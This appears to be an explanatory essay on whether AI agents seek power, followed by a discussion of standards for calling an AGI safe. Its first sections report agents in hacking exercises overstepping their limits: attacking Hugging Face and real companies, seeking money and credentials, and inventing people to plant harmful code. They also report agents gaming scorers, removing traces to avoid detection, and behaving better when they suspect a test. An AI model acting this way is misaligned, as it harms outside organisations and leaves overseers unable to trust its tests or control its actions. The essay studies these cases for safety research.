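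Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. So they spent days looking for a general way to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were less interested in stealing solutions, because many of them were already confident that their task had no solution.

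As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the flags alone would have been enough for a pass. The agents could therefore have cheated without anything they took afterwards, including the ability to run code on Hugging Face's servers, but they thought they needed it. How much access an agent seeks depends on what obstacles it believes it faces, and its developers may not know what it believes.

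Much of the agents' behaviour fits Bostrom's theory of instrumental convergence. Agents with many different tasks wanted the same information, tools and helpers. One agent organised the others and sent about a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. But Bostrom's theory is about agents with very different final goals, and these agents all wanted a pass from the same scorer. About 95% of them were also copies of a single research model.

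The agents also didn't protect themselves as Omohundro's chess robot would. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs so that the others could learn from the result, and some crashed their runs. Many of the volunteers had little to lose because they were nearly out of time or thought they had already spoiled their chances. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have gained nothing by helping. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help "peers". This isn't very reassuring, because Carlsmith's main worry was AIs acting together.

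The agents' interest in Hugging Face fell sharply on July 12. Many runs had ended by then, and the attack had produced nothing useful for fooling the scorer. If the lack of useful results caused the drop, this is good evidence for the shortcut interpretation, because agents that valued access more generally would have had a reason to keep exploring. But both things happened at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which one caused it.

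The evidence about motive has other limits. The investigation did not cover the following week, when agents got further into OpenAI's own systems, or how training had produced the behaviour. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the attackers, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that their account of the attackers' reasoning may therefore be too charitable.

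### Money for a phone number

At least one agent has also tried to get money for a task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four incidents in which Claude agents got into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the agents with one.

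In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a harmful software package. To do that it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider, published the package, and eventually got into a real security company's database.

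An agent that looks for money to get a phone number, which it needs to get an email address, is clearly pursuing instrumental goals. But this agent apparently wanted only enough money for the phone number. An agent that wanted money more generally would still have had a reason to look for it after getting the address. Anthropic found no evidence that the agents in any of the four incidents had a goal beyond the exercise, though they took far more than their exercises were meant to involve.

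Reading an agent's reasoning may not be enough to tell what it was trying to do. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted this as the explanation for the model's behaviour. Anthropic has since changed its mind. Its researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that would let it continue, and that the model was reckless in pursuing the task.

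The other models behaved somewhat differently. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, but carried on in most of the reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company with the same name as the fictional one, but treated the attack as allowed. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Unlike the tireless maximiser of the classic argument, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, and broke into outside systems only after finding that it couldn't.

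### When the ordinary route was open

So far, agents seem to overreach mainly when nothing else will work, but a case from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. This time the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

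In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its challenge. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible without going outside it. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended and went outside it anyway, and these runs are the clearest evidence so far of agents seeking more than their task required.

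One agent also left behind accounts with instructions for using them, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them. It was unusual in these incidents for an agent's gains to outlast its run. However, no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The testers also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because they had assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need that instruction. AISI could not determine how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

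Smaller cases show the same pattern. AISI found that a model had run code on an outside internet service while trying to cheat on another test that was accidentally impossible. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that gave itself permission to edit something it wasn't supposed to touch, then removed the traces. Tools for reading the model's internal activity labelled the removal a cleanup to avoid detection. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to solve the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. The final version seems to behave better.

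*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an agent trained to carry out long tasks with software tools, used computing power for unauthorised purposes during training. This case is harder to classify. It may be an example of instrumental convergence, but only if the extra computing power served something the agent was trying to achieve. The agent may instead have stumbled on a strange way to use a computer, without gathering resources for a purpose.

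### How training could cause this, and cure it

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring is flawed, an agent can learn to exploit the flaw. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this with four games that each contained a different loophole, such as a way to tamper with the reward. Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. An agent that has learned to do this might, without seeking power, look for the scorer whenever a task proved difficult, as the ExploitGym agents did.

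The real incidents may not have begun this way. When Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found no single cause. Examples appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour made biased reasoning rarer in a separate test. This suggests that developers have some control over the problem even if they don't fully understand its cause.

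Even if the shortcut interpretation were completely right, it would be only partly reassuring. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and an agent that cares only about such a task has little use for power next month. But an agent that treated access limits the same way during a five-year project could meet Carlsmith's condition that the motive last long enough to gain power and use it. Such an agent would still want resources only for its task, but people in its way would be hardly any safer.

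### Falling rates

In Anthropic's tests, more capable models have overreached less, which is the opposite of what we should see if overreaching came simply from being good at pursuing goals. The company ran several models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%.

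Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models in it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the company's report on Mythos 5.2 about whether models notice they are being tested. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during an audit of its behaviour, and an AI judge looked for signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice the model made.

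| Model | Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Took a severely harmful action in the simulated incident | Awareness of a test shaped a choice in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | about 80% | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | about 30% | 35% |
| Opus 5 | – | about 30% | 32% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | – | – |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | – | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | – | 43% |

Most of the sandbox scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so a model that stayed within its limits had to fail most of them. Mythos 5.2 nearly always stayed within its limits. This shows that, at least in these tests, a very capable model can give up on a task when finishing it would require taking something it shouldn't. It is probably the best evidence that training can make it rare for models to exceed their limits.

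Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, also express suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which makes their test results harder to interpret. Suppose a model never takes outside credentials when it suspects a test, but takes them 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 85% of the scenarios, its measured rate will be 0.15 × 20% = 3%. A model that takes credentials 3% of the time whether or not it suspects a test would get the same result. In real use, where there might be little to make either model suspicious, the first would take credentials nearly seven times as often as the second.

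*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous peralice, reports a small experiment which suggests that a model can cheat less when told it is being tested. Peralice put models in an environment with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line telling it that it was in a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. In an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 still cheated, and peralice's impression was that it exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did.

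This work took a few days and studied cheating rather than taking access, and peralice calls it tentative. The added line may have worked partly as a reminder to behave well. Even so, it is worrying that the cheating rate depended so heavily on one sentence. Without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, which might be a real improvement or might mean that Fable 5.2 was already suspicious.

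Test awareness probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files far less often than Mythos 5.1 (3.3% against 21%), yet the audit found that awareness shaped their choices about equally often (36% and 35%). This comparison is rough because the audit and the sandbox test used different scenarios. Awareness might also have come to affect behaviour more strongly without becoming more common. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does, or in which direction.

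A model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, but worse if it thinks nothing around it is real, because it sees no one who could be hurt. In the simulated incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. Their rate of about 30% could therefore overstate how often they would do this on the real internet. Or they might, like Mythos 5, have found a convenient reason to continue.

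Researchers can't correct for any of this unless they know when a model suspects a test, and they may often miss it. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI has also written that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. More realistic tests should help, but they become harder to create as models get better at telling tests from real use.

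### Observations that would separate the two

If these are shortcuts, agents should stop taking them once they have a legitimate way to finish, or once someone makes clear that a route is forbidden. The evidence is mixed. Opus 4.7 attacked less often when it saw signs that the attack was unauthorised. However, the ExploitGym agents knew that only the specified weakness was allowed and went to great lengths to get around the rule, and some of AISI's agents had a legitimate route and didn't keep to it. The shortcut interpretation also predicts that agents will take roughly what they think a task needs and then stop seeking more.

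Instrumental convergence would look more likely if agents with unrelated tasks and different scorers kept gathering the same resources. It would look much more likely if they kept money or access after finishing their tasks, or gathered more the longer they expected to keep working. Researchers could test this by giving agents a solvable task, leaving spare computing power within reach, and telling them halfway through that they have already passed. An agent whose only goal was to pass should then have no further use for the computing power. The test would still provide little evidence if the agents recognised that they were being tested.

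Records of ordinary work avoid some of this problem. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its monitoring flagged unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 in every million, and that these actions were aimed at completing the user's task rather than at any independent goal. Monitoring can also miss unwanted actions that it doesn't recognise. Anthropic's first search for incidents like that of Mythos 5 covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained a fourth case. A later search of 481 million transcripts, from tests, training and other internal work, found nothing else as serious.

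The evidence so far therefore better fits the view that the agents were looking for shortcuts, since nobody has shown that any of them wanted resources for anything beyond their current task or similar work by other agents. It is weaker evidence about what agents with longer tasks would do. One clear case of an agent quietly saving up money or computing power after finishing its work would count heavily against the shortcut interpretation. We would learn very little from a further fall in the sandbox figures, say from 3% to 2%, unless we also knew what the model believed about the sandbox.

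## Three standards for calling an AGI safe: no risk, low risk, and better than even odds

Better evidence about AIs' goals would change how likely a catastrophe seems, but people would still have to decide how low the probability must be for an AGI to count as safe. Some people insist on zero risk, others would accept a risk like that of flying, and Yudkowsky has written that he would accept any probability below 50%. These thresholds don't mean much until we know which outcome each one refers to.

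### What the coin toss leaves unchanged

The coin toss from the 2021 exchange is a good way to test a definition of safety. If a developer tosses a coin before running an AGI and destroys the AGI on tails, the chance of a catastrophe is at most 50% however dangerous the AGI is, but the toss has not made the AGI any safer.

The total risk is the product of two probabilities:

total risk = P(the AGI runs) × P(catastrophe, given that it runs)

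The coin lowers the chance that the AGI runs. It has no effect on the conditional risk, which is how likely a catastrophe is once the AGI does run. Suppose that half of the AGIs a developer might build would cause a catastrophe, that the other half would do their work safely, and that the developer can't tell which kind they have:

| What the developer does | Chance that it runs | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of safe, useful work | Conditional risk |
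|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs it without checking | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Destroys it if a coin lands tails | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Destroys it 99 times in 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Destroys it if it fails a good test | 50% | 5% | 45% | 10% |

The test in the last row rejects 90% of the dangerous AGIs and 10% of the safe ones. It destroys AGIs as often as the coin flip does, but an AGI that passes the test is only a fifth as likely to cause a catastrophe as one that survives the coin flip.

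If an AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, destroying it 99 times in 100 before it runs lowers the total risk to 0.5%, but it reduces the benefit just as much. A developer who still wanted an AGI would build another, and if they kept going until one ran, the total risk would be back at 50%.

The commenter who proposed the coin also asked how any device could be certain to destroy the universe when a paranoid developer or a solar flare might stop it early. This is a fair point about total risk, but the claim about the lightcone concerns what an unaligned AGI would do once it was running. Another commenter replied that someone who destroys an AGI before turning it on may not really have created one.

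A developer could also cheat by putting the coin toss inside the software, so that the AGI starts up, tosses the coin, and switches itself off on tails. This would halve the measured risk, even though the AGI technically runs every time. Asking the AGI only to add two numbers would lower the measured risk even further. So a useful definition has to specify a task and count only the runs in which the AGI really attempts it. The coin then makes no difference, because runs that end on tails aren't counted.

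The definition must also specify which outcomes count. If safety meant only leaving the lightcone alone, an AGI that blew up the Earth would count as safe, an objection raised in the 2021 thread. Counting every catastrophe solves that problem but still leaves out other serious harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, criticise the habit of defining the field by catastrophic risks from future systems. They want it to cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. Their objection concerns a field of research rather than what makes one machine safe, but it partly applies here. If only catastrophes counted, an AGI that ruined a million people's lives while curing a disease would be considered safe.

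Almost any widely used machine does some harm, so a definition of safety that counted every harm equally would rule out nearly all machines. The acceptable probability of a harm has to depend on how bad it is. The rest of this discussion is about how improbable a catastrophe should be for an AGI to count as safe.

### Why no test can show that the risk is zero

In the strictest sense, a safe AGI would have no chance of causing a catastrophe. No amount of observation could justify claiming that an AGI meets this standard. Under Bayes' rule, we update the probability of a hypothesis by multiplying it by a factor that depends on how well the hypothesis predicted the new evidence. Zero times anything is zero, so someone who gave catastrophe a probability of zero could never revise it, whatever evidence they saw.

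Testing can provide an upper limit on the failure rate. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is only probable because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of a perfect record over that distance. To be 95% confident, we could claim only that the rate was below about three per million miles.

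Even that limit holds only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they got used to them. They also mention that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though testers had examined it for several months. An AGI would be harder to test than a self-driving car or ChatGPT. It might recognise that it was being tested, as some current models do, and nobody could run a million trials of a system if one failure might kill everyone involved.

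### Impossibility theorems

Some writers argue that a guarantee is impossible even in principle. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) relies on a result about the halting problem that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church reached independently in the 1930s. No single algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

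Suppose a perfect harm checker could determine whether running any given program on any given input would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would reach the harmful part only if T stops, so checking it for harm would also determine whether T stops. No program can determine that in every case, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

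The proof is correct, but developers need only a proof about one program, which they choose, rather than a checker that works for every possible program. A program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to check. A checker could also return "don't know" for the hard cases, and developers could refuse to run those programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can verify restricted classes of programs, such as train-scheduling software. They think this doesn't help with a superintelligence, which could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. But an ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and people still prove things about the particular software on it. An AGI is so much harder to verify than train-scheduling software because its input would be the state of the world.

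They also compare the task to a puzzle about very simple abstract machines. Among the machines that have a given number of internal states and eventually stop, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2016 about 40 machines with only five states remained unresolved. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. So people can sometimes solve a particular case of a problem that has no general solution, but this one took decades, and an AGI would be vastly more complicated.

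Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that mathematics limits how far anyone can use one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk at all, which is a narrower claim than their paper's title. They point out that nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway because they are confident enough for practical purposes. The researchers doubt that we could have the same confidence in a superintelligence, but they acknowledge that computability theory can't settle the question.

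The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), arguing that even if someone built a safe AGI, no one could prove it was safe. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who notes that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Goertzel doubts that anyone could prove in advance that an AGI would keep roughly to its original goal, except for an imaginary design that would need far too much computing power to build.

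Dalrymple and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the point about physics. Today's theories are extremely accurate within certain limits, and a design could require the system to stay within those limits. They admit that physics alone isn't enough, though. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics, so a proof of safety would need biological premises, which could be wrong.

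### What a proof can cover

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious case for proof in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that proof is the only way people could be sure of controlling an AGI, because no machine, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They propose building AGIs from "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that running it will meet a formal specification. Secure hardware in computers, drones and DNA synthesisers would operate only with a valid proof.

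Under this plan, nobody needs to trust the AI that wrote the software. Checking a proof is quick and simple, even though finding one can be extremely hard. One checker that can handle nearly all of mathematics is 300 lines long. People would write the specification with AI assistance, AIs would write the code and the proof, and humans would keep control of the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof would be enough. According to Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from them. Because computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AGI may find it.

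This is right for a computer considered by itself, if we have a complete description of how it gets from one state to the next, because we could in principle list every state it can reach and check whether any of them breaks the rule. The argument is weaker for effects on the outside world, because our axioms about people and their surroundings are incomplete. Similarly, we may be unable to prove that a harmless drug is harmless only because we know too little about the body.

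The paper gives "don't drive humanity extinct" as an example of a complex requirement, but leaves this specification, the most important one, for later. It then discusses easier ones, such as making it impossible to get into a computer without valid credentials.

### A program that never crashes

In 2023, verifying even a small operating system took experts enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to change that soon, and it has. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, working from the compiled code that a processor runs. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

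EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs, each of which feeds data to one of the libraries. For any input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program will finish normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks. This is far stronger than ordinary testing, which can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The guarantee applies to programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a particular type of processor and of the Linux operating system. The libraries might still have other bugs.

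A program could have this property and still be useless or even dangerous. An image library could turn every photograph upside down without ever crashing. A program could also send a laboratory an order for a deadly virus and then finish normally. The proof covers how the program uses memory and whether it stops properly, but the harm from the virus order comes from what the laboratory does next.

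Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties somebody has verified. The computer can check the proof, but people still have to trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker. Well-known verified systems have had bugs despite extensive review. Keles also thinks that correctness gets harder to define the closer software comes to its users. It is fairly clear what a database should do, but there is no formula for a comfortable car seat. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, makes a similar point about the startups that now offer AI verification. Somebody has to specify how an application should behave before an AI can prove that it does, and designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it.

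Proofs about code could still make an AGI safer by strengthening the software used to contain it, but they would not have prevented some of the incidents of 2026. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, the agents got onto the internet because of a configuration error, and this would have happened even if the software that connected them had no memory errors. To rule out that incident, someone would have had to specify that the agents must have no route to the internet, then prove this about the whole system, including how its operators had configured it.

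### Adding a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, try to close the gap between code and its effects. Their framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in that model. For an AI that designs medicines, for instance, the specification might limit how harmful a molecule can be.

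The verifier may produce a proof that the AI will never violate the specification, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computing power. An AI could therefore be "guaranteed safe" in this sense with a risk above zero, as long as the risk had a trustworthy limit.

Errors in the world model put a ceiling on any such guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If a proof covers n steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, we should believe that the AI will meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

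(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose an AI acts once a second and the model has a one in a million chance of being wrong each time. After a million steps, or less than 12 days, the formula guarantees only about a 37% probability of safety. The true probability could be much higher, since a wrong prediction needn't lead to harm, but the proof doesn't show that it is. To guarantee a 99.99% probability of safety over the same period, the chance of an error would have to be about one in ten billion per step.

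People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list a range of things each person might do, without predicting which, and the verifier would have to show that the AI was safe in every case. This avoids relying on a doubtful psychological theory. However, the wider the range, the harder it is to prove that the AI is safe. If the model allows people to do anything, that includes misusing whatever the AI gives them, so the only AI that satisfies the specification may be one that does nothing.

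Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world is not too complicated for such a model. An AI could be a serious danger, they say, only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and if that is possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. But modelling the world well enough to verify an AI is harder than modelling it well enough to take over. An AI trying to take over has to predict the results of only one plan, and it can choose a plan that is easy to predict. The verifier's model has to be accurate about everything the AI might do. People also have to be able to understand it, whereas the AI's own model could be as obscure as the rest of its workings.

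Their stronger reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to build such models even if they never support a guarantee for an AGI acting freely in the world. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for narrower systems, such as those that control aircraft.

### Yudkowsky's bar

Yudkowsky (2022) set a standard at the other extreme from proof in *AGI ruin*, which lists 43 reasons to expect that AGI will be lethal. According to *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some pivotal feat of engineering "with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than one billion people". By "pivotal" he meant, roughly, enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroyed the world. His complaint was that, with the methods of the time, people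 were unlikely to achieve even an outcome with survivors, not that they couldn't make alignment perfect or provable.

Later that year, Nate Soares, who had worked on the "cheap lunch" theorems and was then running MIRI, adopted this as his definition of a safe AGI. He pointed out that the definition contains nothing about certainty or proof. He doubted that anyone would be able to prove much about the AIs that matter and didn't think such proofs were worth pushing for. According to Soares, MIRI's strategy never depended on them, though people often assume it did.

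Soares's definition also excludes AIs that are safe only because they are too weak to destroy the world, which developers can already build. It requires the AGI to be capable of ending the acute risk period, the time during which any of several developers could build an AGI that causes a catastrophe. He worried that the word "safety" would otherwise lead researchers to build something harmless and useless and then argue that it counted as an AGI. He also rejected the idea that safety is infinitely more important than everything else. In ordinary engineering, people accept some risk for a large enough benefit, and he wanted AGI to bring about a very good long-term future, which requires more than survival.

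The exact figure of 50% mattered less to Soares than it might appear, because he believed that anyone who got below it had probably done so by keeping their AGI too weak to be much use. If the AGI was powerful enough for the task, its developers must have solved most of the alignment problem, and it should then be easy to make the risk far lower. On this view, very few useful AGIs would have a risk of about 40%, because the risk would be either well above 50% or far below it.

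Readers suggested some exceptions, and one asked about an AGI that was essentially a set of virtual people. Yudkowsky had written in 2018 that he would be fairly content to give certain people he trusted enormous power if he expected them to hand it back, so copies of such people might qualify. Others worried that power would corrupt them. The main objection was that giving a virtual person human values would already require solving the alignment problem, unless someone could copy a real brain, which one commenter thought unlikely before AGI.

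Another suggestion was an AGI that could think only about very small physical structures, and not about itself or its operators. It might design advanced machinery without being able to plan a takeover. A sceptic answered that it would need a human's help whenever something unexpected happened, which would make it more like a sophisticated tool than an AGI. These exchanges mostly support Soares's claim that safety and usefulness are hard to combine, but they don't show that a developer who combined them imperfectly could easily do better.

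### Can 51% become 99%?

Soares supports that last step with an analogy to a probabilistic circuit, a device that uses random numbers to answer a question and is right only some of the time. He says that if it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 51% of the time, it probably isn't hard to make it right much more often. The standard way to do this for circuits is to run the circuit many times with fresh random numbers and take the majority answer.

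The number of runs follows from a short calculation. In n independent runs, the expected number of right answers exceeds half by 0.01n. The typical random variation in that number, its standard deviation, is about 0.5√n. For the majority to be right 99% of the time, the lead has to be about 2.33 standard deviations:

0.01n ≈ 2.33 × 0.5√n

This gives an n of about 13,500. In that many runs we expect 6,885 right answers, and we need only 6,751. A computer can do this almost instantly.

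If an AGI with a 49% chance of causing a catastrophe goes wrong, no one may survive to count the votes, whereas a circuit's wrong answer does no harm before the vote. The chance of getting through even ten independent runs of such an AGI without a catastrophe is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840.

Developers could avoid this by having many AGIs propose plans and vote on them before anyone carried one out. But the calculation requires the errors to be independent, and copies of one AGI would share any flaws from its training. If there is a 49% chance that training produced an AGI that wants to take over, there is a 49% chance that all 13,500 copies want to, and the vote is no safer than relying on a single copy. Using different designs would help only to the extent that they failed for different reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two backup components each fail independently one time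 in 100, both will fail together only one time in 10,000. If they also had a shared weakness that disabled both one time in 500, that weakness would account for nearly all of the risk.

A more basic difference is that the circuit's 51% is a matter of chance, since fresh random numbers give it a new opportunity each time, while the AGI's 51% would come mostly from our ignorance. A particular AGI either has dangerous goals or doesn't, and we don't know which. One reader objected to Soares's figure on related grounds, arguing that an AGI would protect nearly everyone or nearly no one, so a 50% chance of killing everyone "isn't a thing". Another replied with the example of an AI whose training begins from a random number, where half the possible numbers lead to an AGI that spares humanity and half to one that doesn't. The probability is then meaningful even though each outcome is all or nothing.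 But once training is over, running the same AGI again won't change which kind it is.

Reducing ignorance requires information, which the good test in the earlier table provides. A tool that could read an AGI's intentions might cut the risk from 49% to almost nothing. One commenter guessed that Soares would name the opacity of current systems as a major obstacle to meeting even the 50% standard.

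Soares didn't claim that developers would literally hold a vote. A better version of his argument is that getting a powerful AGI to do something useful with even odds of survival would take a deep understanding of how its goals form, and people with that understanding could probably find most of the remaining faults. Whether this is right depends on where the remaining risk comes from. If a dozen independent faults each have about a 5.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 50%. Fixing half of them lowers it to about 29%, and more work of the same kind would lower it further. But if the risk comes from one question that nobody knows how to answer, such as whether the AGI is only pretending to be friendly, past progress on other problems might not help at all.

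The history of bridges offers him some support. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers could study many collapsed bridges. One of Yudkowsky's main reasons for pessimism is that people can notice and fix the faults of weaker AIs, but a misaligned AGI might kill them before they could try again.

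### Does the bar permit mass death?

The strongest reaction to Soares's definition came from a reader who compared AI researchers to Stalin and asked whether Soares would really release an AI with a 25% chance of killing over a billion people and a 50% chance of killing hundreds of millions. Others replied that nobody wanted to release such an AI. They thought Soares was describing how far developers were from success, and that an AGI that met even this standard would be a huge improvement on the death of everyone, which they expected by default. Soares also said it should then be easy to reduce the risk dramatically, which supports this reading.

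However, Yudkowsky's phrase "I'll take it" is about accepting an AGI, not just measuring difficulty, and whether to accept a 49% risk depends on the alternative. Running the AGI would nearly halve the danger for someone who agrees with MIRI that the chance of extinction is otherwise above 90%, but would make it almost five times greater for someone who puts that chance at 10%. It may also be possible to wait for a safer system, in which case even a pessimist should prefer to wait. The figure makes sense as permission to run an AGI only for people who share Yudkowsky's pessimism and believe that there is no time left.

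Taken literally, the standard also allows some terrible outcomes. An AGI certain to kill 900 million people would meet it, because it would have no chance of killing more than a billion. So would one that took permanent control of the world without killing anybody. Soares would not regard either as a success, because avoiding mass death is only part of his goal. But anyone using his definition to decide whether an AGI is fit to run would also need to rule out the loss of human control and set some limit on smaller disasters.

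### As safe as an aircraft

Most people would probably set the acceptable risk of catastrophe somewhere between zero and 50%. A commenter on Soares's definition suggested that "safe AI" implies no risk at all, while "AI safety" sounds more like "aircraft safety", which allows for a little. Dalrymple and colleagues expect some AIs to become at least as critical to safety as aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and think those AIs should have to meet standards at least as strict. Above a certain level of capability or risk, developers would have to demonstrate that their systems were safe before using them.

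The low-risk standard fits how people treat other dangerous technology. People don't require proof that an aircraft will never crash, but they wouldn't board one with a 49% chance of crashing, even if its designers had made great progress. The low-risk standard also avoids the main problem with demanding zero risk, which is that no AGI could ever qualify, however much good it might do.

But "as safe as an aircraft" is incomplete without a unit. Aviation risk can be measured per flight, per hour or per year, and an AGI might run continuously for decades. If it had a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe each day, the chance over ten years would be about one in 270. A developer could honestly quote either number, but the daily one would sound much safer.

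The standard must also cover accidents of different sizes. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend what engineers call a societal risk curve, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of each magnitude. The curve might allow a small accident every few years but a large one only once in many thousands. This would partly answer Harding and Kirk-Giannini's complaint, because ordinary harms would have their own limits. However, regulators couldn't check the limits on catastrophes such as extinction against experience, as they can when they count plane crashes to see whether an airline is meeting its target.

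So a low-risk standard also needs rules about evidence. An aircraft's wings behave the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, and investigators can usually work out the cause of a crash from the wreckage. But some AIs behave differently when they suspect a test, and an AGI's first catastrophe might leave no one able to investigate it. A developer and a critic could agree on a maximum risk and still disagree about whether a particular AGI met it. The developer might point to a million successful tasks, and the critic might reply that none of them gave the AGI a real opportunity to take over.

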